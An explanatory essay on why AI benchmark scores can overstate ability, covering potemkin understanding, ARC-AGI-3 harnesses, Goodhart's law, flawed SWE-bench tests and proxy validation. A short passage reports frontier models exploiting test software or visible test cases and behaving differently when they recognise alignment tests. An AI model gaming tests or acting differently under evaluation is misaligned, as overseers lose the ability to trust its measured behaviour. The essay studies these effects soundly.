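Language models now take many exams written for people, such as school, university and medical exams. Even when the wording of the questions gives no cues to the answers, a pass may be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a simple formal argument.

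"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a way of understanding a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. Let *f*\* be the correct rule and *F*ₕ the set of rules that people actually hold, right or wrong. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if *f*\* is the only rule in *F*ₕ that gives the correct answer to every question in *S*.

Suppose people understand "haiku" in only three ways. Some know that it has lines of five, seven and five syllables, some think the pattern is five, eight and five, and some think it is any three-line poem. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to identify the first group, because only they will say no. Now suppose a model has learned that a haiku is a short poem about nature. If the test poem is about a train, the model also says no and passes, even though it would call any short nature poem a haiku.

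When a model passes a benchmark without understanding the concepts it tests, Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. But an exam only needs to include, for each misunderstanding a model is likely to have, a question that the model would get wrong because of it, whether or not people share the misunderstanding. HANS, for example, tests whether a model thinks that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", a mistake few people would make.

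To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models were right 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept to classify examples, write new ones and edit given ones. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognizes that its words don't rhyme.

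The "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. The models therefore got about 27.5 per cent of the classification examples wrong. For writing and editing, 0.40 is the actual share of failures.

Mancoridis and colleagues also used an automatic method. A model that had answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, wrote related questions, answered them (sometimes with a deliberate mistake) and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong in about 31 per cent of cases, which after doubling gives a rate of 0.62. They call this rate a lower bound, because a model that wrongly accepts its own mistaken answer has also misunderstood something but is not counted.

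There is a clear gap between defining a concept and using it, but it may not be peculiar to machines. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it, which is why good exams include problems as well as definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues recognized this and simulated a stricter keystone in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. That helped only modestly. But success required ten more correct answers, which a model that gets 90 per cent of such questions right would achieve only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

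"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" supports its claim that the tasks weren't too hard for people with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have been more convincing. The paper's formal definition also doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. If passing a keystone (a set of questions that people should answer correctly only if they understand the concept) means holding exactly the right rule, a chess teacher who overlooks a pin late in the evening doesn't understand pins. A fair comparison between people and models has to account for how often errors occur and whether they follow a pattern.

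Mancoridis and colleagues add that the models are inconsistent as well as mistaken. GPT-4o contradicted its own earlier output in about 32 per cent of cases, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, did so in about 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39 per cent of the writing tasks, so inconsistency can't fully explain the failures. The logical point doesn't depend on these rates, which come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026.

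### Two arguments from 2020

The shortcut results fed into an argument that no amount of text could give a model understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The form of language is what anyone can observe of it, such as marks on paper or characters in a file.
2. Meaning is the relation between these forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
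3. A model trained only to predict text gets form and nothing else.
4. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation to things outside it.
5. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well, partly because the other islander reads sense into the replies. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks for advice. The octopus cannot help her because it doesn't know what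 bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller expected the objection that BERT did well on tests of meaning, and they answered it with results from Niven and Kao and from McCoy and colleagues. This was a fair answer to that objection at the time, but poor results on a test can't establish that no model trained on text could do better.

One strong reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. The islanders exchanged a limited range of messages, whereas a language model's training data includes manuals, arguments, geographical descriptions and computer programs shown with their output. A model can best predict the output of a program it hasn't seen by learning what the commands do. Bender and Koller accepted a version of this for the programming language Java. They granted that a collection of code may include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs,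 but held that a learner that can use these tests has access to more than form. If so, the third premise is false of much ordinary training data. It fits current models even less well, because many also train on images and on feedback from running code.

Others would reject the second premise. Some words clearly get their meaning from things in the world, but much of what people know about "inflation" or "cousin" is how these words relate to other words. Someone who has never met a cousin can still understand the term. On this view, a model could learn a good part of meaning from text but lack another part, such as what red looks like.

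The most radical reply is that understanding is nothing more than sufficiently varied success. It has roots in Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of whether they can pass for a person in conversation. People have no other way to judge one another's understanding. A teacher decides that a pupil understands fractions because she can add them, draw them, explain them and spot a mistake in someone else's work. The octopus story relies on the same kind of evidence, because the octopus's failure to answer reveals its lack of understanding. If it had given good advice about bears, and about everything else the islander could think of, the claim that it understood nothing would be much harder to defend.

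This reply is strong, but it doesn't make a high benchmark score sufficient evidence of understanding. The test items have to vary in ways that would expose a shortcut, and 10,000 items written by the same workers vary very little in those ways. BERT scored 77 per cent on a test of arguments, but its score fell when researchers reversed the claims. Someone who defines understanding by performance therefore has as much reason as Bender and Koller to care which questions the test contains.

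Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, took up that question for reading tests. Their argument doesn't depend on what understanding ultimately is:

1. A reading test should show whether a system has grasped the content that an application needs.
2. Test designers have mostly chosen questions because they seemed difficult, without first specifying that content.
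3. A set of difficult questions may therefore cover some of the content many times over and leave other parts out.
4. Designers should first specify what a reader needs to grasp for a class of applications, and then write questions that cover it systematically.

Dunietz and colleagues propose that a reader of a short story should know where things are, when events happen, how one event causes another, and why the characters act as they do. They consider questions a good enough format for testing this, as long as something other than difficulty determines what the questions cover. Adversarial NLI illustrates the problem with difficulty, since its later rounds were too hard for RoBERTa but did not show which part of the meaning the model had missed.

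Even with a definition, the half-input check is still necessary, because workers who write questions about characters' motives can leave cues just as easily as workers who write contradictions. People will also disagree about the definition, and a lawyer and a film critic need different things from a text. But they can at least argue about a written definition, and a user can compare it with the job they need done.

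### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids many of these problems. Its small turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It doesn't use hypotheses written by hurried crowdworkers, and the official results come from private games. Even so, the same model got two very different scores on the day of its release.

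According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the model's number of actions, so a model that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 gets 1 per cent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, not the reasoning between them. A model can therefore reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

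ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. These are the scores by how much reasoning the testers asked for:

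| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a harness could matter this much, with results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped its oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

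Astra's score of 99.9 per cent measures how efficiently it learns these games when its reasoning is kept from one move to the next. This is the better score for comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between moves. The score of 62.7 per cent measures more narrowly how well Astra plays when it must write down everything it will need later. That is a real skill, but a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also find the games much harder. There is also a hint in the Standard results that the harness interferes with the model, because Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. It possibly put more of its reasoning into the notes when it had no private reasoning.

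The lower number is also hard to interpret, because two different kinds of performance would produce a score of about 63 per cent. A model could complete every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline (1 ÷ 1.26²), or it could match people on five levels out of eight and fail the rest. ARC Prize observes that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped a game, which makes the second explanation more likely.

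The Standard harness makes models easier to compare by giving them all the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7 and Sol's 7.8, both on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. But the same interface isn't equally fair to models trained to work with different kinds of memory. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and the cost, but not a harness made for the benchmark.

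Evidence supports his distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that when Duke University researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-made harness, it scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness suited and zero on an unfamiliar one. In that case, the people who wrote the harness supplied most of the understanding. Astra's adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so this objection doesn't apply to its 99.9 per cent score.

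The choice of harness can also change the ranking. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. If Fable's 97.72 per cent also comes from an adapter, GPT-6.2 leads with adapters and Fable leads with the Standard harness. For someone choosing between them, the better guide is the harness closest to the software they will use.

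Neither score shows whether Astra is generally intelligent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates" the benchmark, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as suggesting that people may one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this model. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of what people do. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) object in general to companies turning a limited performance into public evidence of "reasoning".

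Even the narrower claim, that a high score reflects an ability to learn unfamiliar games, needs support from other games. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Running Astra on Witness with both harnesses would be an easy way to check whether its 99.9 per cent score carries over to games that ARC Prize didn't design.

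## What happens when a proxy is used to select and to train

If Claude Opus 5 was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, its high score is weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games than the same score from a model without such training. A proxy can lose validity in this way even if its items and scoring rule stay the same. Researchers check a new proxy on existing systems, which nobody has yet selected or trained for their scores on it. If the proxy becomes widely used, developers keep the candidate that scores highest on it and train the next system on similar tasks. The original check may be only weak evidence that the proxy is valid for systems produced this way.

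### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government tries to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Donald Campbell made the same point about schools in 1976. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but would lose their value once teachers taught to raise the scores.

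The law covers several mechanisms. Picking the highest scorer favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. Strong selection can also pick out unusual candidates for which the proxy no longer tracks the target. Finally, developers or the systems themselves can adapt to the test. (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes, has four categories because it separates deliberate gaming from well-meant changes that raise only the score.)

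### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let the proxy and target scores both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The highest of 100 independent proxy scores averages about 2.51. A candidate with proxy score *p* has an expected target score of *rp*, so the winner's expected target score is about 2.51*r*. With 10,000 candidates, the highest proxy score averages about 3.85, and the winner's expected target score is about 3.85*r*.

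| Correlation *r* | Expected target score, best of 100 | Expected target score, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 3.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

At *r* = 0.5, half of the winner's proxy score doesn't carry over to the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone and considers it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with. A developer who knows *r* can estimate the winner's target score by multiplying its proxy score by *r*.

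Selection is still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would score 0 on average. With *r* = 0.5, the best of 100 candidates on the proxy is about as good at the target task as the best of six tested on the target. The proxy is therefore more efficient if testing a candidate on the target takes more than about 17 times the resources of testing it on the proxy. The winner on the proxy has a roughly 8 per cent chance of being below average on the target.

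The proxy is much less useful for choosing among the candidates that score highest on it. If *r* is 0.5 across all candidates, it is only about 0.23 among the top tenth on the proxy and 0.18 among the top hundredth. It falls because the top scores are close together, while their errors are as large as those across all candidates. Popular benchmarks often have this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the leading models well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

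The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that the developer selects only on the proxy, and that the two scores are jointly normal. Independence is doubtful for models that share most of their training data, and without it the best of 100 would score closer to the average. The normality assumption matters more, because it implies that each extra point on the proxy comes with an average of *r* more points on the target, however extreme the score.

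### Extreme scores with unusual causes

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 had the test answers in its training data, which adds 10 points to its proxy score and nothing to its target score. Everything else is as before, including *r* = 0.5. A pool of 100 candidates usually contains no such model, so the winner's expected target score falls only from 1.25 to about 1.14. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them almost certainly wins, with an expected target score of about 0.75. On average, the developer who tested 10,000 candidates therefore ends up with a worse model than the one who tested 100.

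A validation study would probably miss the problem. The correlation across all candidates drops only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a sample of 200 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no model with the answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is an error independent of it, and ask how well *M* tracks *G* among the candidates with the highest *M*. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

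- If *G* and *ξ* are both normal, the correlation among the top candidates approaches zero, but extremely slowly.
- If *G* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *ξ* follows an exponential distribution, where large errors are more common, the correlation reaches zero at some point. Selecting harder after that neither helps nor hurts.
- If *ξ* follows a power law, where huge errors are more common still, and its tail is thicker than that of *G*, the correlation among the top candidates becomes negative. A higher score is then a sign of a worse candidate.

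El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have thick tails, a developer whose proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal shouldn't be more selective than the top 49 per cent. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would be far too strict for normally distributed errors, as the table shows, but a developer can't tell which kind of error they have from a correlation measured on ordinary candidates.

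### Adapting to the test

So far, the developer has only chosen among fixed candidates. Training changes the candidates, which can increase the error directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. The language model then learns to write longer answers that are no better. Length did predict quality in the original data, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.

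A system can also exploit the test itself. The same 2022 paper described its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026, Ulurmak and Kurban cited cases of frontier models that exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task.

A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that part, but not all, of the model's improvement over earlier models on certain alignment tests came from recognizing that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested.

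Adaptation can do more damage than noise because people or training algorithms raise the score in whatever way is easiest. Multiplying by *r* doesn't correct for this, since *r* describes the systems before they adapted.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each began with a report of a fault or missing feature that a programmer then fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that came with the fix. It has to write its own change, called a patch, and passes if the patch satisfies those tests and breaks nothing that worked before.

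Some of the tests in SWE-bench rejected correct patches, and some of the issue reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of the ability to solve real software problems. Soon, developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

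By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of them:

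- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct patch didn't need. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working patch with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't mention. One programmer had fixed three faults at once. The model read about only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
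- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. These problems do the most harm when the benchmark is used to compare models stronger than o3. The 362 problems that o3 solved consistently are worth 72.4 percentage points. The developer of a stronger model would be competing for the other 27.6, and 16.4 of those come from problems that were close to impossible to pass fairly.

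Leaked answers make scores too high, the opposite of the error that unfair tests cause. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

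OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorized the problems, with up to 15 turns of questioning on each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the serious cases for such leaks.

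These examples are good evidence that answers leaked, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the leaks added to scores. It reports that models exposed to a problem during training were more likely to solve it, because they had the extra information needed to pass the unfair tests. The two flaws therefore reinforce each other. A capable model fails on "get_annotation" unless it was exposed to the original fix, which contains the function's name. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training, and stopped reporting scores. OpenAI was judging a test on which it competed with other companies, but its first evidence of leakage concerned its own model, and readers can compare its examples with the public code.

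### SWE-bench Pro

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. On the 731 public tasks, the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After software agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

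Some of the new flaws let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found that tests checking too little were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the tasks, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4 per cent. The other broken tasks had overly strict tests, or incomplete or misleading descriptions.

The 80.3 per cent score is a warning sign. By the agents' count, about 170 tasks were broken in ways that would tend to make a correct solution fail, which leaves 561. The best model passed 587, so it must have passed at least 26 of the broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 36. The model may have inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code, which is a legitimate skill, or it may have known the original fix.

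Others had found similar problems. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's figure for tasks that are unfair to correct solutions comes to 23 to 25 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Better wording in the tests would not prevent this, because the copied patches are correct.

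### What maintainers would accept

Even a fair test covers only part of what makes a patch useful. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that works, but they also want it to be readable by others and to come with its own tests and documentation.

The research organization METR compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its patches passed the programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to use, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing patches were acceptable, a sample of four would contain no acceptable patch about 6 per cent of the time. The reviewers estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of work on average, on tasks that took the original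 programmers 1.3 hours. A patch judged not ready to use could therefore still save a user a good deal of time.

The second comparison is much stronger. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had once accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

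With this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Poor code quality was a common reason for rejection, but some patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

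METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests were unfair. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 problems. With so few problems, the true rate could still be nearly one in five. OpenAI also concentrated on the problems where unfair tests were most likely, and asked whether a patch worked rather than whether a maintainer would accept it. Both findings can be right, because the tests reject some patches that work and also accept many that a maintainer would send back.

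A gap between test scores and acceptance shows that the tests are an imperfect proxy, but the gap may have existed from the start. Goodhart's law predicts that it will widen as developers compete on the score. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a Goodhart mechanism can't be identified from a symptom alone. For SWE-bench Verified, the best-supported mechanism is leakage, because OpenAI has examples of models reciting the answers.

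### Rankings that survive

Heavy use doesn't always ruin a benchmark. By 2019, researchers had spent years choosing image recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet photographs. That year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a copy of the benchmark from new photographs, and the models' ranking held up. If years of selection had mostly favored models that happened to do well on the original photographs, the models that had gained the most from it should have fallen behind on the new ones.

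SWE-bench Pro provided a newer example before its own problems were discovered. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that the four models that led on SWE-bench Verified also led on the new tasks, which Scale AI had designed to contain code the models hadn't seen. Their scores were considerably lower, but the new tasks were harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much leakage had inflated the old scores. That the same four models led also doesn't mean they stayed in the same order.

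Leakage may often leave a ranking intact, since developers train on much the same public code and their models' scores may rise by similar amounts. Selection also weakens a strong proxy's correlation with the target much less than a weak one's. A correlation of 0.95 across all candidates is still about 0.78 among the top tenth, while a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.23.

A small lead on a proxy is harder to trust. In METR's second comparison, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than code from Anthropic's models. The test scores would have been almost no help in choosing between the two for a project with strict maintainers.

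## Checking a proxy against the target task

METR measured how far test scores overstated the quality of models' patches by having maintainers judge the same patches. Researchers can check any proxy this way if they can measure the target. The check takes at least as much effort as the target task, so it is mainly worthwhile for a proxy that researchers will reuse many times without measuring the target.

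### How to run the comparison

Suppose a hospital's developers have ten explanation designs and want to know whether a simulation task will identify the ones that help doctors most. They could proceed as follows:

1. Choose designs that differ in quality about as much as the designs they will want to compare in future.
2. Test every design on both tasks, assigning participants to designs at random.
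3. Rank the designs on each task and measure how well the two rankings agree.
4. Calculate how much that agreement could vary by chance.
5. Repeat the test with new designs that played no part in developing the simulation task.

The choice of designs matters because one very bad design can make a useless proxy look good. If nine designs show no correlation between the two tasks, and the tenth is five standard deviations below their average on both, the correlation across all ten is 0.71. That would show only that the simulation task can distinguish a very bad design from the others.

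A simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs of designs that both tasks rank in the same order. Ten designs form 45 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on language model tests, calls this share "decision accuracy" and suggests that it will be lower when the scores are close together or the test is noisy.

The estimated correlation between proxy and target scores is often very uncertain. If ten designs give a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95. With 40 designs, it would run from about 0.65 to 0.89.

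The last step guards against a proxy that fits only the cases its designers looked at. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) wanted to rank 18 language models on six hard reasoning tests without running the tests. They had 80 candidate measures, all reflecting how well a model predicts the next word of a solution written by a stronger language model. When they used the results of all six tests to find the best combination of three measures, its ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking. When they chose the combination on four tests and tried it on the other two, the average was 0.78. The correlation may be lower still for new models, because the models used to choose the combination were also among those it ranked.

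An experiment with only two conditions, like the two explanation types in the Harvard study, gives one pair of designs to compare. If the proxy ranks that pair wrongly, it doesn't always rank designs correctly, but one pair can't show how often it is wrong. A correlation doesn't help either, because with only two points it is always 1 or −1.

### Chains of correlation

Researchers who can't run the target task may instead compare a proxy with an intermediate measure. For example, they might find that simulation scores correlate at 0.6 with scores on a quiz about how the model works, and cite an earlier study in which quiz scores correlated at 0.6 with the quality of doctors' decisions. These two correlations don't establish that simulation scores predict the quality of decisions even slightly.

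They may not. If *a* is the correlation between the proxy and the intermediate measure, and *b* the correlation between the intermediate measure and the target, the correlation *c* between the proxy and the target can lie anywhere in this range:

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) ≤ *c* ≤ *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = *b* = 0.6, this is 0.36 ± 0.64, so *c* can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

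If all three measures are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the simulation score is 0.6 times the quiz score plus 0.8 times a remainder uncorrelated with the quiz. Decision quality is also 0.6 times the quiz score plus 0.8 times its own remainder. The correlation between simulation and decisions is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, plus 0.64 times the correlation between the two remainders. Multiplying the two published correlations to get 0.36 is right only if the remainders are uncorrelated.

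The remainders in simulation scores and decision quality could easily be related. Long explanations might raise simulation scores, because people have to study them, and lower the quality of decisions, because busy doctors skip them. If length fully explained both remainders, their correlation would be −1, and the designs with the best simulation scores would tend to produce slightly worse decisions.

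A chain guarantees a positive correlation only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Two correlations of 0.8 guarantee at least 0.28, and two of 0.9 guarantee at least 0.62. These guarantees hold only if all three measures describe the same population of designs. If one study tested film-review classifiers on students and the other tested diagnostic programs on doctors, the formula gives no limit.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

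Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. A cancer trial that measures how long patients survive needs many patients and years of follow-up, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that changes sooner, such as tumour size. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* states that a good surrogate should predict the effect of a treatment on the outcome that matters.

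This is a stricter requirement than predicting which patients will do badly, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial took patients whose irregular beats had responded to such drugs in a preliminary phase and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Results published in 1991 for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, showed that 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Suppressing the irregular beats didn't remove the danger, and the drugs themselves could cause fatal rhythm disturbances.

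A developer can make the same mistake with explanations. Suppose people who predict a model's answers well also make better decisions with its help. To raise simulation scores, which measure how well people predict those answers, the developer adds a line to each explanation that reveals the answer. Scores rise to nearly 100 per cent, but a doctor who already sees the model's recommendation gains nothing from the extra line.

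In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, quotes his aim that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". The version in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, has four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
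2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no further significant effect on the true outcome.

The fourth condition means that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the true outcome. In symbols, *P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*), where *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. For explanations, *Z* is the design, *S* the simulation score and *T* the quality of decisions. If two doctors have the same simulation score, knowing which design each used should not help predict who will diagnose better.

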